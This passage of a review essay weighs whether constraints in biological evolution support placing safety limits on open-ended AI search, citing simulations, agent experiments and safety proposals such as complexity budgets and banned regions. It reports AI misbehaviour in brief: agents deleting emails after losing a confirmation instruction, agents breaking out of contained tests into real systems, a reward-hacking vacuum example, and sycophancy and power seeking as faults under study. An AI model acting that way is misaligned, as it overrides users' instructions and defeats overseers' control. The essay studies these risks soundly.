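All these experiments had targets, so they say little about open-ended search. Sharma (2026), in *Genesis*, tried to remove the targets. In this artificial world, a genome's survival depends on meeting physical limits, including a metabolic cost that rises faster than its length. Making a genome four times as long multiplies that part of its cost by eight. Genomes that meet the limits then compete on energy efficiency, resource acquisition and the stability of their interactions, with no single score that combines the three. (A sceptic could say that the designer still chose what to reward, though far less specifically than a target would.)

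Two other mechanisms sustain the population. One adjusts the severity of the limits so that 70 to 90 per cent of the population remains viable. The other archives varied genomes, cuts back dominant lineages and reintroduces old genomes when novelty falls too low.

Sharma counted a run as sustained if at least a tenth of the changes to genomes typically lasted more than 500 generations. In the first experiment, 7 of 12 runs met this standard after 10,000 generations. That was significantly better than four alternatives, including a version with fixed limits and an algorithm that searches directly for novelty. With so few runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 30 to 80 per cent. Removing either the adjustable limits or the archive raised the failure rate from 42 per cent to more than 90 per cent, so resource limits alone did not keep evolution active.

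The stricter test, for open-ended growth, required the complexity of the organisms' expressed traits, measured by how hard they were to compress, to keep rising. In every successful run of the first experiment, complexity levelled off between 140 and 155, although the organisms kept changing.

The second experiment let organisms alter their surroundings by releasing a lasting chemical. Sharma compared ten runs of 50,000 generations with ten sham runs, in which organisms were penalized for releasing the chemical but none of it reached the environment. The sham runs are a good control because they separate the effect of the chemical from the effect of the penalty. The organisms' behaviour was equally complex in both groups, and the complexity of their expressed traits stayed at zero. Because trait complexity never rose above zero, the experiment can show that the chemical did not start its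 growth, but it is a poor test of whether the chemical could extend growth already under way.

A third experiment also protected new types from immediate competition. The real and sham runs began to differ in genome size and number of species, but the experiment used only two starting conditions and ran for only 500 generations. No experiment has passed the test for open-ended growth. Sharma suspects that fixed physical laws may be part of the problem and plans to let the laws evolve. Fixed laws could explain the plateau, but so could the way this world encodes its organisms or the way complexity is measured.

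### Admitting only surprising ideas

A search can also limit which ideas are worth trying. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested such a limit on AI research agents. Teams of agents running on the language model Claude Opus 4.8 proposed and tried ways to train a particular fault out of a smaller model, then built on whatever scored best. The score combined several public tests of the fault, and a method did not count if it clearly damaged the smaller model's general abilities.

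Left alone, the agents tended to converge. For sycophancy, the habit of giving in to a user's mistaken belief, 98 per cent of the proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95 per cent used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Different starting points did not prevent this convergence. In a test on a third fault, five agents that each began with a different human idea explored more widely than five that shared one, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods.

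The researchers therefore reran the search on sycophancy and power seeking with a filter. Another language model, with access to web search, rated from 1 to 100 how surprising each proposal would be to someone who knew the literature. Only proposals that scored above 60 went to training. The agents could keep submitting new proposals, and the scoring of results stayed the same.

The novelty rating of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. Some increase was nearly inevitable, since the filter had already removed everything rated unsurprising. Less predictably, the filtered search also beat the unfiltered one on sycophancy and matched it on power seeking, as measured by the tests that the agents were trying to improve.

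The researchers also tested the winning methods with Petri, an automated audit designed to elicit bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. The pattern reversed on this test. The surprising method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, while the surprising method for sycophancy was worse than the ordinary one and barely better than no training. Which search looks better therefore depends on both the fault and the test.

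Results from two tasks can show that such a filter need not ruin a search, but not that it usually helps. If the filter made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, it would come out ahead on both tasks a quarter of the time, but here it came out ahead on only one. Each winner is also the best of many noisy scores, so a single lucky score could decide a comparison. The study covered ten faults. By luck alone, the filter would win on at least nine of them only about once in 93 attempts, so running it on the other eight, with several searches for each, would be much more informative.

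## Whether the biological case supports limits on open-ended AI

The researchers who put a novelty filter on their AI agents chose that limit and could have removed it. Nobody chose the limits on living things. Anyone who argues from biology to AI has to get across this gap, and the weak points are easier to find if we take the argument in steps:

1. Evolution has always worked under constraints, and it has gone on producing new forms.
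2. So a constrained search can go on producing new things.
3. Some of the constraints on evolution helped to produce the new forms.
4. The limits that developers would place on an AI system are like the constraints that helped.
5. So developers can choose limits that keep an AI system creative.

Few biologists would dispute step 1. Step 5 may mean only that some limit leaves a system creative, which is true but not useful. For example, a developer could forbid a program-writing system to use variable names longer than 100 characters and expect no loss of creativity. Or step 5 may mean that some limit tight enough to prevent serious harm still leaves the system creative, which is what developers want. Harm does not come up in steps 1 to 4, so even if they are all true, they support only the part about creativity.

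### Evolution as an existence proof

*A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (Momennejad and Raileanu, 2026) comes close to stating the first two steps. It calls evolution an "existence proof" that recombining reusable parts under constraints can keep producing novelty for a long time. Besides the Hox genes, it cites the core chemical reactions that organisms recombine to live anywhere from deep-sea vents to the Arctic, and the immune system, which shuffles a finite set of gene segments to make antibodies against pathogens the animal has never encountered.

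Given a finite set of parts P and a set C of ways to combine them, the closure L(P, C) is everything that repeated combination can reach. If at least one way of combining parts can be applied again to its own results, the closure is infinite. For example, zero and the rule "add one" give all the natural numbers.

A system can have an infinite closure without being creative, as one that counts upward forever does. Momennejad and Raileanu accept this and point out that an unconstrained set of parts also has an infinite closure. They treat the problem as finding the *smallest* set of parts and rules that covers the useful tasks. Evolution is evidence that such a set exists, at least for building organisms, but it doesn't show how to find one for software.

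Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer a definition that excludes counting. Imagine an observer who tries to predict a system's later products from its earlier ones. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

- Its products are novel. If the observer stops learning at any point, then after every product there will eventually be another that is harder to predict.
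- Its products are learnable. The more of them the observer has seen, the easier the later ones are to predict.

Counting fails the novelty condition because an observer who has learned the rule can predict every number. A television showing static also fails it once the observer has learned how the static is distributed.

Hughes and colleagues give two examples that bear on step 2, one in which constraints helped a system produce novelty and one in which they limited it. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that experts could learn from. Hughes and colleagues say that the rules of Go made the search for these strategies tractable. AdA is an agent that trains in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its novelty starts to level off after about a month, because the range of tasks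 and the size of its neural network are limited.

So a constrained search can keep producing new things (step 2), but a particular one may stop, possibly after a long time. Anyone who had tested AdA for a week would have concluded that its limits did no harm.

### Whether the constraints did any of the work

Momennejad and Raileanu also make a version of step 3. They argue that pressure to keep its set of parts small forces a system to find parts it can reuse, instead of accumulating fragments that each work for one task and fail on the next. This argument resembles McInerney's case for a fixed genetic toolkit, and the simulated insects that did best when regulatory links were penalized give it some support.

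To test it, they propose measuring how often a part turns up in unrelated kinds of task, and keeping the set of parts fixed while the environment changes, but they report no results. They also mention a likely objection from the "Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that more computation and data work better than structure that people build in. If Sutton is right, a small set of parts might help early on and hold the system back later.

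Chutaux (2026) claims in *Creativity in AI as Emergence from Domain-Limited Generative Models* that creativity in AI arises within bounded domains of knowledge. In one experiment, a network trained only on a set of images produced pictures that stayed close to them. A different network that also received literary texts from the same period produced more varied pictures. This comparison is weak support at best, because it changed the network and added material, so it can't show that a narrower domain helps. The paper also deliberately proposes no measure of creativity.

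The better evidence for step 3 comes from the experiments with moderate scarcity and with a penalty on connections. Step 3 is true because it covers only some constraints, but this makes step 4 harder to establish, since an AI limit would have to resemble the penalty on connections rather than the fixed number of neck vertebrae in mammals.

### Evolution was not trying to prevent harm

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, ask whether and how developers can constrain an open-ended search so that its products are safe. Evolution is a poor guide to that, because a lineage can succeed by harming others. The organisms that cause malaria and tuberculosis evolved under the same physical laws as their victims. A microbe's new way of invading a cell is a functional novelty by Mayr's definition, and it counts as a success for evolution under constraint.

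Simulated evolution has had similar results. Ecoffet and colleagues describe Tierra, a digital world in which self-copying programs share a limited memory. Its designer started it with one handmade program, and evolution then produced parasites, followed by hyperparasites, which exploit parasites, in a continuing arms race. Tierra's limits did not prevent parasitism. Parasitism was also a large part of what made Tierra interesting, and a rule that kept out every parasite would have prevented the arms race too.

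It may be difficult for one limit to both preserve an open-ended AI's creativity and prevent harm. A limit can preserve creativity without reducing harm, and one that removes the harm can also remove some of the creativity.

### Rules that a system can break

Unlike a limb, which cannot evolve a way around the law of the lever, an AI system may well find a way around a rule. If breaking the rule raises the system's score, the search will favour whatever breaks it. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, rewarded for collecting dirt, that might discover it can puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt repeatedly.

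A rule can also fail when nothing rewards breaking it. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) recounts a reported incident with an agent running on the software OpenClaw. The user had told it to ask for confirmation before acting on an email inbox. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software condensed the contents and lost the instruction. The agent started deleting emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had broken into real organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to be contained.

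A rule that can be broken resembles a local constraint in biology, such as the usual number of neck vertebrae in mammals, which changed in sloths and manatees. Some imposed limits are closer to physical law. A program on a computer with no network connection can't send an email, however useful that would be. Physical law is therefore a better comparison for limits on what a system can do than for instructions about what it should do, though people can make mistakes in designing either.

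### Biases that evolved with the system

Past selection built many of the helpful biases described in earlier sections into development, so they were not limits imposed from outside. A rule that an AI developer writes in advance has not been shaped by selection in this way.

Sheth and colleagues point out that an open-ended agent and its environment both change, so guidance that worked early on may stop working. They define the risk of a future product as the harm an observer expects from it, given what the observer knows now, and call the product acceptably safe if that risk is below some threshold. A later, stranger product may exceed the threshold even if current ones don't, so establishing that current products are acceptably safe doesn't establish that later ones will be.

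Momennejad and Raileanu's proposal is closer to the biological case, because the system would learn its own parts and keep those that prove reusable. But a bias that evolves with a system reflects whatever the search rewarded, which may not be what anyone wanted. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish what the designer hopes for, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. For example, evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, and humans ended up with hunger and sexual desire. Those drives worked well enough in the ancestral environment, but people now use birth control, and in rich countries more people die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

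Ecoffet and colleagues don't regard this mismatch as purely bad. They argue that much of what people value, including justice and deep intellectual work, exists because humans can depart from what evolution rewarded. A designer who perfectly controlled what agents pursue might prevent the equivalent in AI. (The same fact is alarming if you are worried about harm, since an agent that can depart from its incentives for good reasons can also do so for bad ones.)

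### Seeing only the survivors

Suppose 1,000 lineages each acquire a tight new constraint. The constraints drive 990 to extinction, and the other ten lineages diversify. A biologist who surveys living species will find ten constrained, diverse groups and no failures, so a success rate of 1 per cent will look like 100 per cent. The fossil record only partly corrects this, because lineages that disappear quickly leave few fossils.

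The sample is even worse for life as a whole. Ecoffet and colleagues note that biological evolution is only one example of open-endedness. It is also not a random example, because anyone studying it must live on a planet where evolution produced intelligent life.

None of this weakens step 2, which needs only one success. It matters to a developer who has one system and wants to know how likely it is to stay creative under a given limit. AI has an advantage over biology here, because a developer can rerun a search. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest running a search for a fixed time, copying its state, and continuing the copies with different random seeds to see how far they diverge. Running some copies with a limit and others without it would show the limit's effects in that system, including failures.

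### Breeding foxes and releasing toads

People have tried to steer living things toward what they want, with mixed results. Ecoffet and colleagues mention that breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations and that wolves became dogs. But "killer bees" came from an attempt to increase honey production, and cane toads released in Australia devastated wildlife without solving the problem they were meant to solve.

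The difference may be how often people could intervene. A fox breeder inspects every litter and decides which animals will reproduce. Someone who releases toads decides once, and the toads then interact with everything else in the country. If so, repeated inspection is more promising for limiting open-ended AI than choosing starting conditions carefully. But the breeders knew what they wanted, and open-ended search is meant for cases where nobody knows what to look for.

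Ecoffet and colleagues compare two imaginary societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including findings that could be used to build weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may tell each other, which would probably slow progress badly. Ecoffet and colleagues don't know where the best arrangement lies between these two. They make few confident recommendations and say the evidence doesn't settle whether the tension between creativity and control can be resolved.

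Hughes and colleagues likewise call how to direct an open-ended system while keeping it open-ended an open problem. They think some direction is necessary even apart from safety, because a system free to explore all of mathematics might spend its time on obscure theorems that nobody needs.

### Safety, speed and novelty

Sheth and colleagues describe a trilemma between safety, speed (how quickly a system produces new things) and novelty (how original those things are). They state it both as the claim that a system cannot maximise all three at once and as the much stronger claim that improving any two necessarily makes the third worse.

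The stronger version can't be true of every system. Suppose a badly built system scores 5 out of 10 on safety, speed and novelty. Fixing a bug might raise safety and speed to 6 and leave novelty at 5. Only a system that is already one of the best possible compromises has to lose something for every gain. Nobody has shown that current AI systems are near that point.

The paper has no measurements of the trade-off. Its closest thing to evidence is a set of reported figures about OpenClaw, which gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days of launch. OpenClaw's registry of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities there. These figures show that fast growth and poor security can occur together, but not that slower growth would have been safer, and they include no measure of novelty.

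In one case, variety also helped with safety. In *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity*, Lim, Reichenbach and Cully (2022) had a six-legged robot learn many ways of walking while it tried to stay within a safe area. They found it important for the robot to have diverse gaits rather than gaits optimised for one objective. With enough variety, it could use one of them to get back to safety instead of waiting for a person to move it.

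Despite the trilemma, Sheth and colleagues think limits are worth having and propose several. One is a complexity budget, which caps how much each product may differ from the one before so that human overseers can keep up. But small steps add up, as they do in Maynard Smith's word game. If each product differs from the last by one unit, a search that keeps going in the same direction will be 1,000 units away after 1,000 steps, and even one that wanders at random will typically be about 32 units away. A budget slows a search without determining where it ends up. That is good for creativity, but the budget makes the search safer only if someone is watching and can stop it.

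Another proposal is to keep exploration close to behaviours that are known to be safe. If this set of behaviours is fixed, the search can never go far and will probably stop producing novelty. If the set grows to include every new behaviour that seems safe, the search can go as far as it could under a complexity budget, but any behaviour wrongly judged safe becomes a starting point for further exploration.

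Sheth and colleagues also propose fixed rules that a system must never break, but admit that such rules can't cover every kind of unsafe behaviour. Some critics say that safety limits on open-ended systems will prove either ineffective or too restrictive. Sheth and colleagues reply that they don't want blanket restrictions on development, and would accept freer exploration in art and games than in drug discovery.

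### One search under three limits

FunSearch, an AI system that writes programs, tests them and builds on the best, can help show which biological findings apply to which limits. According to Sheth and colleagues, it took roughly a million iterations to find a useful new rule for packing objects of different sizes into as few bins as possible.

Suppose the developer first limits the system to a library of 20 approved functions that it can combine but not change. A program of ten function calls can then take about 10 trillion forms, which leaves plenty of room for novelty. The biological counterpart is the conserved toolkit of animal development, where the benefit seemed to come from parts that work dependably and can change independently, not from having few parts.

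The kind of parts a system has matters more than the number. Momennejad and Raileanu contrast their proposal with existing "library learning" systems, which look for shared functions that make a set of successful programs shorter. They ask instead whether a part that was useful in one kind of task reappears, in the same role, in an unrelated kind. Functions taken from packing programs may be excellent for packing but useless for scheduling deliveries. Similarly, the evolved logic circuits lost their head start when a new goal shared no parts with the old ones. If the best packing rule needs an operation that the library lacks, the system will never find that rule.

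A library offers some safety too, because a system can't use a function it doesn't have. But the developer has to consider what the included functions can do in combination. Leaving out the function that deletes files achieves little if the library includes one that writes files, since the system can destroy a file by overwriting it with a blank one.

A developer could instead allow every function but set a compute budget. If every program still competes for the same score, a shortage of computing time is more likely to make the system concentrate on whatever already works. Moderate scarcity did produce more types in the experiments, but those results depended on an advantage for rare types, which a cap on computing time does not create. To get the effect seen in Avida, the developer would have to divide the credit among programs that solve the problem in the same way.

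The most directly applicable finding is that smaller populations produce fewer mutations. Suppose, for simplicity, that each iteration has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the new packing rule. A million iterations would then find it 63 per cent of the time, and 100,000 would find it less than 10 per cent of the time. A budget also does little to prevent harm, except by giving the system less time to come across something harmful, because a dangerous program may be short and quick to run.

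A cap on the size of each program works differently from a cap on the total. It resembles the penalties on connections and on logic gates, which had opposite effects on adaptability because they favoured different designs. A developer would have to find out whether short packing programs tend to be simple and adaptable or just cryptic.

The last option is *a banned region*. The developer lets the system use any function for any length of time but forbids, say, every program that connects to the internet. This option addresses harm most directly. It is also the one the percolation results apply to, but they are reassuring only about scattered bans, and a ban on internet access removes a whole block of related programs. If the easiest route from a slow packing program to a fast one goes through a version that downloads a table of good solutions, the ban may block that route even though it allows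 the programs at both ends.

There is evidence that searching one region of a design space improves the designs found in neighbouring regions. *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023) describes MAP-Elites, an algorithm that divides the possible designs into cells according to their features and keeps the best design found so far in each. It picks occupied cells at random, mutates the designs in them, and puts each offspring in the cell that matches its features if it beats the current occupant. According to *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), searching all the cells together gives better designs in each cell than searching each one separately. Banning a cell may therefore also worsen the designs found in neighbouring cells, because they lose a source of starting points.

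One way to reduce how much novelty a search loses to constraints is to keep the forbidden designs but not use them. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021) describes a search for novel spaceship designs that maintains two populations, one that satisfies all the constraints and one that breaks at least one of them. The rule-breaking population evolves toward the border of what is allowed, and any offspring that cross the border move to the other population, which makes both populations more diverse. Keeping forbidden designs works here because generating a bad picture of a spaceship harms nobody, but a program that connects to the internet may do damage the first time anyone runs it.

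Of these options, the library has the best biological support as an aid to creativity. The compute budget has some support, but only when combined with a way of rewarding difference, which a budget doesn't provide. The ban does the most to address harm but has the least support, since the biology shows at most that some bans leave a route to novelty open.

### Filling some niches without discovering others

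Ecoffet and colleagues propose a test, called selective discovery, that could help show whether a ban of this kind can work. The experimenter would give the MAP-Elites algorithm a list of wanted niches and a list of unwanted ones, where a niche is a cell of the map. The algorithm, which selects the designs that reproduce, would have to find a high-scoring design for every wanted niche without ever discovering one for an unwanted niche.

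The word "ever" makes this very hard, because in the ordinary algorithm nobody knows a design's niche until the computer has evaluated it, and by then it is too late. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) describes the same difficulty for a cleaning robot that loses points for breaking a vase but may have to break one before it can learn not to.

The algorithm would therefore have to predict what a design's offspring will be like. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that it could use how the niches' meanings are related. For example, if the niches were kinds of picture and the unwanted ones were weapons, it might avoid breeding from pictures of tools. The predictions would need to be extremely accurate. For a search that produces a million offspring to have a 95 per cent chance of avoiding every unwanted niche, each offspring can have at most about a one-in-20-million chance of landing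 in one.

The test would measure whether the search can avoid the unwanted niches and what it loses by doing so. With two more sets of runs, it could also test step 4. One set would have no banned niches, which would show whether the ban slowed the search or helped it, as it would if the strong claim were right. The other would ban the same number of niches at random. If random bans did little damage and bans on related niches did a lot, the mathematical difference between scattered and structured prohibitions would also hold in a working search.

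Literature searches turned up no run of this test, though one may exist. Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest a simpler version, in which a robot has to discover as many new behaviours as possible without ever crashing into a wall. Lim and colleagues' walking robot comes close to this simpler version.

Before the robot tries a new gait, a learned model predicts where the gait will take it, and the system rejects gaits predicted to end in a danger zone. Lim and colleagues tried several versions of this rule. One uses a safety score that runs from 0 at the edge of the danger zone to 1 at the safest point the robot has reached. From a position with score ε, the robot may use only gaits predicted to end at a score above ε(1 − ε). This threshold is 0.09 whether the robot starts at 0.9 or 0.1, so from 0.9 it can go almost anywhere, while from 0.1 it can hardly move closer to danger.

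With rules like this, the robot learned a full repertoire of gaits without anyone resetting it, so a strict limit still allowed a lot of variety. But the robot could still leave the safe area, and the method includes a procedure for getting back. The robot's first gaits are random because the model has no data to learn from yet, and the rules apply only to where a gait ends, not to every point along the way.

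Lim and colleagues also assumed that the robot already had a map of the danger zones. A program-writing system would lack this advantage, because nobody has a map that shows which unwritten programs are dangerous.
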